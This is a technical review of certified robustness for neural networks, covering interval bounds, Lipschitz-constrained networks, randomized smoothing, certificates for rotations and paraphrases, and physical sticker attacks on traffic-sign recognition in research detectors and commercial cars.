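An adversarially trained network can still be hard to verify. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 72.41% robust accuracy against L-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first ten test images, for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none of them. They put the network's certified accuracy at about 0%, but a sample of ten images is only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it is below 26%.

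Certified training puts the bounds into the training loss. For each image, it calculates an interval for every class score, then computes the cross-entropy loss from the lower bound for the true class and the upper bounds for the other classes. For the two-neuron network, this loss would depend on the interval bound of −0.1 instead of the true minimum of 0.1. Training on it pushes the weights towards values for which even crude intervals give a positive margin.

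Networks trained on tighter bounds usually end up with lower certified accuracy than those trained on looser ones. Melis and colleagues cite work that attributes this to a less smooth loss, which is harder to minimise. Interval bounds are looser, but so pessimistic that a network trained on them alone loses much of its clean accuracy. Recent methods therefore mix the interval loss with an ordinary adversarial loss.

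AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues propose, uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a second network, the student:

loss = (1 − α) · (distance between the student's output on the attacked image and the teacher's output on the original) + α · (interval loss).

The weight α is small. In one experiment it ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05, and certified accuracy collapsed when α was too low. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent.

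| Network | L-infinity limit | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| AD-CERT student | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| AD-CERT student | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

For the student at 8/255, the proof shows that at least 35.84% of test images resist every allowed change, and the attack shows that at most 36.69% do. A stronger attack could therefore lower the measured figure by less than one percentage point. This certainty comes with lower accuracy. The student misclassifies 46% of unaltered images, compared with about 6% for the leading adversarially trained network, which also withstands AutoAttack on twice as many images at the same limit.

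The advance over earlier certified training is small. For perturbations of 2/255, the best earlier result that Melis and colleagues list for a ReLU network is 64.60%. Their table gives 64.41% for the MTL-IBP method, but the creator of a competition benchmark reached 66.04% with the same method and basic architecture. How researchers implement and tune a method can therefore matter more than which method they choose.

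Time limits also distort the comparison. A wider version of that network in the same competition benchmark had a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 14.33% of the test images, against 6.58% for the narrower network. If all the unsettled decisions were robust, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.61% and the narrower one's 72.62%. At 1,000 seconds each, the wider network's 1,433 unsettled images took almost 17 days of computing time.

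Training for certified accuracy may also produce the less robust network. In a controlled comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT had 65.20% certified accuracy and a rival method, CC-DIST, had 59.80%. Under AutoAttack, CC-DIST had the higher accuracy, at 69.97% compared with 68.38% for AD-CERT. Either network could have the higher true robust accuracy.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

Another way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the score can change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of K if

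|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for every x and x′.

An adversary has to move the input by at least |f(x)|/K to bring the score f(x) to zero, so the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. With more than two classes, f is the output class's score minus a rival class's score, and the certified radius is the smallest value of |f(x)|/K over all rivals.

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. In the two-neuron network, under the L2 norm, the first and last layers each have a constant of √2 and relu has a constant of 1, so the product is 2. The certified radius at (0.6, 0.4) is therefore 0.3/2 = 0.15. This is also the true robustness radius, since the score falls to zero at (0.6, 0.55). The corners of the square from the earlier proof are about 0.141 away, so the disc of radius 0.15 contains the whole square. This proves that the decision is stable throughout the square,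 which interval bounds could not prove.

The product is exact here because the first layer stretches every direction equally. Usually it is far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Ten such pairs would give a product of about a million, making the certified radius about a million times too small.

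Researchers avoid this by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this approach to two billion parameters. Each block multiplies the data by orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and replaces some values with their absolute values. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts replace ordinary convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a plain shift, possibly with a change of sign.

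LipNeXt keeps each matrix orthogonal during training by multiplying it by a small rotation. An ordinary training step would instead add a small correction, and the result would generally no longer be orthogonal. Calculating the rotation exactly is slow, so the method approximates it with the first few terms of a series and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255. A separately trained model for radius 1 has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. At the smaller radius, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison, BRONet, has 52.3% clean and 40.7% certified accuracy, with 86 million parameters and additional synthetic training images. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is half a point higher without the synthetic images, but it has 23 times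 as many parameters. The gain at radius 1 is larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%, though the earlier model has only 51 million parameters.

More computing power may bring further gains. On a set of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers eventually stopped helping, with certified accuracy at 26.9% for 64 layers and 26.8% for 128.

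These radii are very small. The usual attack limit for ImageNet allows L2 changes 43 times as large as the smaller radius. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, a change of 36/255 alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level, and a change of 1 alters each by about two-thirds of a level. The certificate also covers more visible changes if they are concentrated, such as a change of 36 levels in one colour value of one pixel.

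The division is valid only if K is an upper bound. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, about twice LipNeXt's figure. Its method passes each image through a large pretrained network and estimates that network's constant near the image. The estimate can be too low, which makes the radius too large, so the reported figure is evidence of robustness but not a proof in the same sense as LipNeXt's.

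### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose internals are secret. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed version that outputs whichever class the original most often gives when random noise is added to the input. The stability certificate applies only to the smoothed version.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every value, and the original classifier outputs class A on a share p of the noisy copies of x. If someone moves x by an L2 distance r, the share for class A is still at least

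Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula describes the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates class A from the rest and the change heads straight for it. Class A keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half. The certified radius is therefore

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A change of 0.3 would leave class A with at least 75% of the votes.

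Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used 2,000 noisy copies of each image, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to estimate its share. Testers must put a lower confidence bound on p into the formula instead of the observed share. If 900 of 1,000 copies receive class A, p is above about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 0.56 instead of the 0.64 that the observed share would give. If the bound is below one half, the method gives no certificate.

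The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all n copies receive class A, the 99.9% lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A radius of 2.5 would require about 24 million copies. Doubling σ doubles every radius in the table, but the extra noise obscures more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise's standard deviation is already half the distance from black to white.

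The best results come from removing the noise before classifying. Some methods use a diffusion model for this. The purification defences that later failed under attack also used one, but in smoothing, a weakness in the diffusion model does not invalidate the certificate, because the vote treats the denoiser and the classifier as one black box. The table compares ImageNet results in percent. Emmanouilidis and colleagues collected the figures for the two diffusion methods, which date from 2022 and 2023.

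| Method | Certified at radius 0.14 | At radius 1 | At radius 2 | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 41.2 | 22.4 | – | 1 pass |
| Smoothed ResNet | 56.1 | – | – | 2,000 passes |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | – | 54.3 | 29.5 | 26 minutes |
| DensePure (diffusion, repeated) | – | 67.0 | 42.2 | 36 minutes |

Smoothing certifies far more images than LipNeXt, and at radius 1 the best method in the table certifies three times as many. But smoothing cannot yet certify images in real time. A car that classifies ten images a second would need 20,000 network passes a second even with the smoothed ResNet. Hu and colleagues point out that most smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images because of the computation required. That sample size leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points.

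Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing can certify a decision wrongly, usually with a probability of up to 0.1%, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. However, when all the votes agree, reducing that probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies for the same radius. The computation needed for thousands of passes is the more serious obstacle.

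### Certified detection of attacks

A system that can refuse to answer can instead guarantee that no allowed change will make it output another class without raising an alarm. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe how to provide this guarantee with a certificate. The system receives an input that an attacker may have altered, and it accepts the classifier's decision only if it can certify that the decision is the same for every input within radius r. If the attacker moved the input by at most r, the original is within that radius, so any decision the system accepts is the one the classifier would have made on the original.

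A certificate guarantees that the decision is stable across all of an input's neighbours. DEM, the screening method proposed for aircraft, lacks this guarantee because it only samples those neighbours and can miss the original input.

The attacker can still force a refusal. In the two-neuron network, a system that requires an L2 radius of 0.1 accepts the input (0.6, 0.4), which has a certified radius of 0.15. If the attacker moves x₂ to 0.5, the score falls to 0.1 and the Lipschitz-certified radius to 0.05, so the system refuses. With Lipschitz certificates, only an input with a certified radius of at least 2r is safe from forced refusals. At an airport, a refusal means someone searches the bag by hand, but a car at a junction must still act when its classifier refuses.

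To reduce computation, Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the full smoothing certificate with a quick test on one noisy copy of each input. They use unlabelled images to set the test's threshold so that, on average, it approves a changed decision on at most 5% of future inputs. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this reduced the number of passes per image from 2,000 to 51. The test approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for the full certificate.

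The 5% is an average over all inputs, so the test could fail much more often on one class than on others. It is also 500,000 times the rate in the earlier safety calculation, which was one misread sign in ten million. The method cannot guarantee an error rate below about 1/n, where n is the number of images used to set the threshold, so a stricter limit would need far more images.

### What a certificate leaves out

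A certified decision can still be wrong. In the smoothing experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the full method certified 70.06% of the images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified decisions was wrong. At larger radii, a certificate can also cover images that people would assign to another class, as happened with the handwritten digits.

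A certificate also covers only a small ball around the image it was calculated for. If a stop sign is photographed at noon, a photograph of the same sign taken a second later almost certainly lies outside that ball. A system can calculate a new certificate for every image it receives, but whether it has time depends on the method. With LipNeXt, this takes one pass through the network and a division, while branch and bound can take 1,000 seconds and still fail to produce a certificate.

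Most changes that drivers would call trivial also lie outside the certified ball. For example, the one-pixel shift of a sharp edge described earlier changes the image by roughly 100 times the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images.

The proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format with fewer than three significant digits, and its proof assumes that every matrix is perfectly orthogonal. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1%, the Lipschitz constant would be 1.03 instead of 1, and every certified radius would be about 3% too large. Engineers can allow for such an error by certifying at a slightly larger radius than they need, provided they can bound the rounding error of the deployment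 hardware.

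## Proofs for larger changes that keep the class

Even a slight rotation usually moves an image far outside any norm ball that current methods can certify. Researchers therefore certify a range of values for the change, such as every angle from −10 to 10 degrees. The rotated versions of a photograph depend on a single number, the angle, so they form a curve in the space of all images. A proof has to cover only that curve.

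Some ranges of changes produce so few images that a tester can run the network on all of them. Shifts of up to three whole pixels in each direction produce only 49 versions of an image, and if the network gives all 49 the same class, the tester has proved that no shift in that range changes the class. Rotation is harder because there are infinitely many angles between any two that the tester tries.

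### Bounding every pixel of a rotated image

One solution is to calculate how bright each pixel can become over the whole range of angles. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a tool that does this.

To rotate an image, software traces each pixel of the new image back to a point in the original. The point usually falls between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones (bilinear interpolation). As the angle changes, the point moves across the original and the pixel's brightness follows a curve. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) notes that this curve can have kinks where the point crosses from one group of four pixels to the next.

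DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines:

1. It calculates the pixel's brightness at a sample of angles and fits a line just below the results.
2. It calculates a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the brightness and the line, which limits how fast the gap can change with the angle.
3. It divides the range into short pieces and measures the gap at the middle of each. The Lipschitz constant limits how much smaller the gap can be elsewhere in the piece.
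4. If the brightness could fall below the line anywhere, it lowers the line by the possible shortfall.
5. It fits a line above the curve in the same way, and repeats the process for every pixel.
6. It passes the lines to a verifier, which tries to prove that every image between them receives the same class.

Suppose the range is one degree wide and the gap can change by at most 0.2 per degree. If the range is split into ten equal pieces, no angle is more than 0.05 degrees from the middle of a piece, so the gap can be at most 0.01 smaller than at the nearest midpoint. If the smallest gap at any midpoint is 0.004, the true gap could be as low as −0.006, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.006. With 100 pieces, the gap could be at most 0.001 smaller than at the nearest midpoint.

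All pixels in a rotated image depend on the same angle, and bounding them with sloping lines preserves this link. Plain interval bounds lose it, so the verifier would have to consider many images that no rotation produces.

DeepG was precise but slow. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, both methods certified 65% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, on a network with 74% clean accuracy. The time per image fell from about 40 minutes to 1.9 seconds. Part of this gain comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

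The speed makes it practical to divide the range into shorter intervals, where straight lines fit the curve better. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the new version certified 86% when Cohen and colleagues used six-degree intervals and 98% when they used one-degree intervals. An alternative that bends the lines to follow the curve reached 91% with six-degree intervals, so shortening the intervals helped more than bending the lines.

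Dividing the range more finely can't make up for loose bounds, however. FGV, a fast tool based on interval bounds, never certified more than 23% of the CIFAR-10 images on the same network, even with the 20-degree range cut into ten million intervals. On a network trained for interval bounds, both tools certified about 63%.

Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but their tool so far certifies only classifiers. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, it certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

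### Smoothing over the change itself

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by taking a vote over noisy copies of it. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapts this method by choosing noise to suit the change. To certify against brightness changes, for example, it brightens or darkens each copy by a random amount, the same for every pixel.

If the random amounts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and at least 90% of the copies receive the winning class, the standard smoothing formula gives a radius of about 0.26. Brightening or darkening the image by less than that cannot change the vote. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is an L2 change of almost 100, whereas the largest radius in the LipNeXt experiments was 1. The certificate can allow such a large change because it covers only one direction.

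The method relies on brightness changes adding up, so that brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3. This does not hold for a real camera when part of the scene is too bright, because the camera records everything above its maximum as white, and darkening the picture afterwards does not restore the lost detail.

Two blurs in a row also equal a single blur whose squared radius is the sum of theirs. Rotations do not combine exactly, because each one interpolates the pixels again. Two rotations of 15 degrees therefore give a slightly different image from one of 30 degrees, so a vote over random angles does not yield a valid certificate.

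For rotation, Li and colleagues rotate the image to a series of sampled angles and use ordinary pixel noise to certify an L2 ball around each rotated image. If the balls together cover the images at every angle in the range, and all have the same class, the decision is constant over that range.

To check this, they bound the interpolation error, the largest L2 distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. They measure the squared distance at many intermediate angles and add an allowance for how much it could grow between those angles. The allowance comes from a Lipschitz constant, which is larger when the image has strong contrast far from its centre, where rotation moves pixels furthest. If the resulting bound is smaller than the radius of the smallest ball, the proof is complete.

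The CIFAR-10 experiment used 556 sampled angles and about 200 intermediate angles in each gap between them. Only the sampled angles need a vote, and each vote can take up to 10,000 passes through the network. The intermediate angles only require rotating the image.

In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the smoothing method certified 70.6% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 63.6% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. DeepG certified 62.5% and 10.6% for the same ranges. The smoothing results have a small chance of error because they depend on random samples of the network's output, which DeepG's proofs do not use.

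The next table gives results, in percent, for 500 ImageNet photographs. The "under attack" columns show accuracy against the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried.

| Change | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
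| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

Smoothing made the network far more robust to brightness and blur. Under attack, the smoothed network did no better than the ordinary one on rotation and considerably worse on scaling, probably because certifying these two changes requires pixel noise, which makes every image harder to classify. A developer gains a guarantee for 26.4% of scaled images but probably loses accuracy on the rest. The ordinary network has no guarantee, but its 49.8% accuracy under scaling attacks is probably not a large overestimate, because an attacker who can choose only the scale has few options.

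### A car that turns, seen by two sensors

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies systems that detect the car in front, including two that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It uses a driving simulator, CARLA, to redraw the scene for each angle, because rotating a flat photograph cannot show the side of a car that was hidden from the camera.

The method also samples angles and covers the gaps between them, but it has to account for both camera images and lidar points. Suppose the camera image can differ from the nearest sampled one by up to 0.4 standard deviations of the image noise, and the lidar points by up to 0.3 standard deviations of the lidar noise. The combined distance is then √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.

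The systems output a confidence between 0 and 1, so COMMIT takes the median confidence over noisy copies instead of a vote. At a combined distance of 0.5, the median at any angle between sampled angles is at least as high as the 31st percentile at one of the sampled angles. If that percentile is at least 0.8 at every sampled angle, the system is certain to detect the car throughout the range. In practice, Huang and colleagues sample an angle every 0.1 degrees and estimate the percentiles from 1,000 noisy copies at each, with an overall statistical confidence of 95%.

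The table shows the percentage of 62 scenarios certified for each change. "Located" means that the predicted box and the true box overlap by more than half of their combined volume. Without any change, all four systems scored 100% on both measures.

| System | Sensors | Turns up to 30°, detected | Turns up to 30°, located | Moves from 10 to 15 m, detected | Moves from 10 to 15 m, located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
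| MonoCon | camera | 75.81 | 0 | 27.42 | 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 50.00 | 53.23 | 61.29 | 48.39 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that systems with two sensors are more robust. The results for CLOCs support this on three of the four measures, but the camera alone was better at detecting a turning car. FocalsConv always detected the turning car but never reliably located it, so how a system combines its sensors seems to matter as much as having two.

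A certified figure of zero can result from a model's failure or from a weak bound. When the car turned, FocalsConv also scored zero for location under attack, so it did fail. SECOND still located the car in about 55% of scenarios under attack, so its certified figure of zero may largely reflect a weak bound.

COMMIT's guarantee is weaker in one respect than the rotation certificates from DeepG and TSS, because it assumes that the sensor data change most at the ends of any tiny interval of angles. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption on examples but did not prove it. DeepG and TSS instead use a Lipschitz constant to cover the angles between samples. COMMIT's 62 scenarios also come from only 15 places in one simulated town, so they are far from independent.

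### Noise shaped by similar photographs

All these methods need someone to write the change as a formula or program it into a simulator, but nobody has a formula for how faces differ. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) estimate the relevant changes from data instead.

For each test photograph, the method finds the 500 training photographs closest to it in pixel distance. It then calculates the main directions in which these neighbours differ and the variance along each. The random noise has more variance in directions where the neighbours vary more.

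Suppose the neighbours have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another. At a noise level of 0.5, the noise has standard deviations of 5 and 0.25. The standard smoothing guarantee requires equal noise in every direction, so the method divides distances along the first direction by 10 and along the second by 0.5, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. If at least 90% of the noisy copies receive the same class, the certified radius in these rescaled coordinates is 0.64. In the original coordinates, the certified region is an ellipsoid that reaches 6.4 along the first direction and 0.32 along the second.

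Niazi and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a network that classifies whether a person is smiling. At a noise level of 0.5, their method certified 92% of 100 test photographs with the correct class, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The network's clean accuracy was also 92%, so the method certified almost every photograph the network classified correctly.

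### Is 92% against 45% a fair comparison?

The two methods used the same noise level but very different amounts of noise. Ordinary noise typically moved a photograph by an L2 distance of 194, and the shaped noise moved it by about 30. Under the heavier noise, the network answered "no smile" to almost everything, which was correct for 45% of the photographs. Niazi and colleagues report this and also compare noise of equal size:

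| Noise | Typical L2 size | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 194 | 45% |
| Ordinary, reduced | 30 | 80% |
| Equal in all the neighbours' directions, none elsewhere | 30 | 89% |
| Shaped by the neighbours' variances | 30 | 91% |

Using less noise accounts for 35 points of the 46-point difference in this comparison. Restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions adds nine points, and shaping it adds two, which is two photographs out of 100. The restriction helps more at a noise level of 1, where it raises certified accuracy from 47% to 82%, and shaping then adds four points. The gap between ordinary and shaped noise remained wide in tests with up to 1,000 photographs, so the small sample does not explain the main result.

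Unlike Li and colleagues, Niazi and colleagues did not retrain the network to cope with noise, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the noise's shape. But retraining would probably have helped ordinary smoothing most.

At this noise level, ordinary smoothing certifies a ball with a radius of about 0.75 in all 150,528 dimensions of the image. The axes of the certified ellipsoid have a root-mean-square length of about 1.8, measured from the centre, but the ellipsoid extends in at most 500 dimensions, so changing a single pixel almost always moves the photograph out of it.

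The ellipsoid almost certainly contains none of the 500 neighbours either, because it extends only in directions in which the neighbours differ from one another. A new photograph nearly always differs from all of them in some other direction too.

The certified change is also much smaller than the changes pictured in the paper, where shaped noise alters people's smiles, mouths and hair. In the rescaled coordinates, a typical noisy copy is about 11 from the original, while the average certified radius is 0.68. The noisy copies contribute to the vote, but the guarantee does not cover changes that large.

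Another limitation is that the guarantee assumes the noise keeps the shape calculated for the original photograph. In practice, a system that receives an altered photograph instead will find a different set of neighbours and use different noise, so the vote may go to another class. Ordinary smoothing avoids this problem by using the same noise for every input.

Large natural variation can change the class. Some neighbours of a smiling face will be neutral faces, so one of the main directions may lead from a smile to no smile. A certificate that reached far enough in that direction would guarantee the answer "smile" for a face that no longer smiles, which is over-invariance. Niazi and colleagues suggest a slight change in the size of a lesion in an X-ray as an example of a meaningful change, but in some diagnoses lesion size determines the class.

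### Sentences as points

In text, paraphrasing takes the place of rotating or blurring an image. Before a network can classify a sentence, another program, called an embedding, turns the sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study how to prove that a classifier gives the same answer to every paraphrase of a sentence. One of their examples is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, however the user words the question.

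Most points in a small ball around a sentence's embedding correspond to no sentence, so a proof for the whole ball may cover nothing that a user could type. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of the embedding space and the meanings of sentences.

Their alternative has four steps:

1. Software generates variations of a sentence by changing characters, replacing words or rewriting it completely.
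2. The embedding turns the sentence and its variations into points.
3. The tester encloses the points in a box.
4. A verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

The tightest region without dents around the points is their convex hull, but computing it takes too long in many dimensions. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the box to fit the points, which leaves less room for unrelated sentences. If the points lie within 0.05 of a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), an upright box has an area of about 1, while a rotated one has an area of about a seventh of that.

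They propose three measures. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof. Generalisability is how many sentences, such as new paraphrases, fall inside the verified regions. Embedding error concerns sentences with a different meaning that fall inside them.

The first two measures conflict for balls, because a larger ball contains more sentences but is harder to verify. Boxes built around paraphrases did better than balls on both measures. Casadio and colleagues compared volumes and attributed part of the improvement to better size and part to better shape.

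Training on the most damaging points inside the boxes generally made classifiers easier to verify than ordinary adversarial training or adding paraphrases to the training data did. Polyjuice, the strongest generator of variations, gave the most verifiable classifiers for every type of region tested.

Embedding error is the hardest of the three to rule out, because nobody can turn an arbitrary point back into a sentence to check what a region contains. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model, Vicuna, to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence falls inside the verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. The proof also does not cover any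 true paraphrase that falls outside the box.

### How closely must the real change match?

Each of these proofs covers a family of changes that researchers defined in advance, and real changes seldom fit the definition exactly. For example, when a camera tilts, new scenery appears in the corners of the picture, but Li and colleagues model rotation by setting every pixel outside a central circle to black.

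They tried to allow for imprecise changes by certifying rotation and brightness together with any additional L2 change of up to 0.05. This certified 26.6% of ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30 degrees and brightness changes of up to 20%. But rounding the values of a 224 by 224 colour image to 256 levels changes it by about 0.44, almost nine times the allowance, and a different background in the corners would change it much more.

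A family of changes can also be too wide, for example if it includes rotations large enough to turn a 6 into a 9. The verifier cannot detect this because it checks only that the decision stays the same. No theorem establishes that a family of rotations, neighbours or paraphrases contains all the changes that preserve the true class and none that alter it. To find out how well a family fits, testers have to collect real tilted signs, faces and questions and ask people to label them.

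## Tests on vehicles, medical systems and other products in use

The experiments and proofs described so far mostly concern a network on its own. In a product, the camera in front of the network and the software behind it can each weaken or strengthen an attack. Traffic signs are a good example because researchers first attacked sign classifiers with stickers in 2017 and have since tried the same attacks on cars sold to the public.

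### Stickers on a stop sign

Altering a real sign is harder than altering an image file. The distance, angle and light change as the car approaches, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker has no control over the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore searched for one change δ that works on many photographs of the same sign. They minimised

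λ · ‖M·δ‖ + printing error + average over photographs i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target class).

The mask M confines the change to areas shaped like stickers. Tᵢ rotates and resizes the stickers to match the sign in photograph i. The loss J is low when the classifier f outputs the class the attacker wants, and the weight λ keeps the change small. The researchers chose where to put the stickers by first running the search over the whole sign with a penalty on the total change, which concentrated the changes in the most vulnerable places.

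They tested the stickers on two classifiers of their own, one trained on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. The table shows how often each attack made the classifier label a stop sign as the chosen speed limit.

| Attack | Classifier | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
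| Stickers imitating graffiti | American | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, so 66.7% is ten of 15 photographs. The car drove at up to 20 miles per hour, and the researchers classified every tenth frame of the video.

The researchers also knew every weight in both classifiers and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When the cropping was partly random, the abstract stickers made the American classifier output the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and any wrong output in 90%. For the German classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

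A car on the road has no one to crop its pictures around each sign, so it needs a detector, a program that finds objects in a whole scene and labels each one. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos. Both found the attacked signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that the tight cropping in Eykholt and colleagues' tests had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own, less accurate box around the sign, so the pattern appears in a different part of the box each time.

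They concluded that no physical pattern had yet been shown to fool a detector, but they did not claim that one was impossible. The sticker researchers provided that evidence the following year in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), using an attack designed for the detector YOLO v2. YOLO v2 missed the stickered sign in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85%) and 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5%). The earlier failure had shown only that an attack designed for one system did not work on another.

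### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars in ordinary use. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They do not say which car gave which result.

As in the transferred attacks on GPT-5, the researchers designed the stickers using public models, in this case the detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, each meant to hide a sign from the detector. Using each attack on both detectors gave six sets of stickers for each kind of sign. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, with one car recognising both. That made five pairings of car and sign type, and 30 combinations with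 the six sets of stickers.

The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour, with three drives for each combination. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car failed to display the sign before passing it. These cars display a speed limit only once they reach the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the limit did not appear at that moment.

| Car and sign | Combinations | Successful | Does the car remember the sign? |
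|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | no |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | yes |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, an overall success rate of 6.67%. RP2 stickers designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB stickers designed on YOLO v5 each hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three drives. The other 28 combinations failed on every drive. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research model to another.

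Poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the gap. On the detectors used in the original papers, the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals or better. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had fooled one unnamed commercial car with it, but it failed on all four cars in this test. RP2 had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, and was one of the two attacks that worked.

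The two averages measure slightly different things, however, because the earlier studies generally counted the frames in which a detector missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. They also ran only three drives per combination. After three successes in three drives, we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above 37%, and after three failures, only that it is below 63%. Pooling the failures gives stronger evidence. If all 28 unsuccessful combinations had the same true success rate, their 84 failed drives would put it below about 3.6% at the same confidence level.

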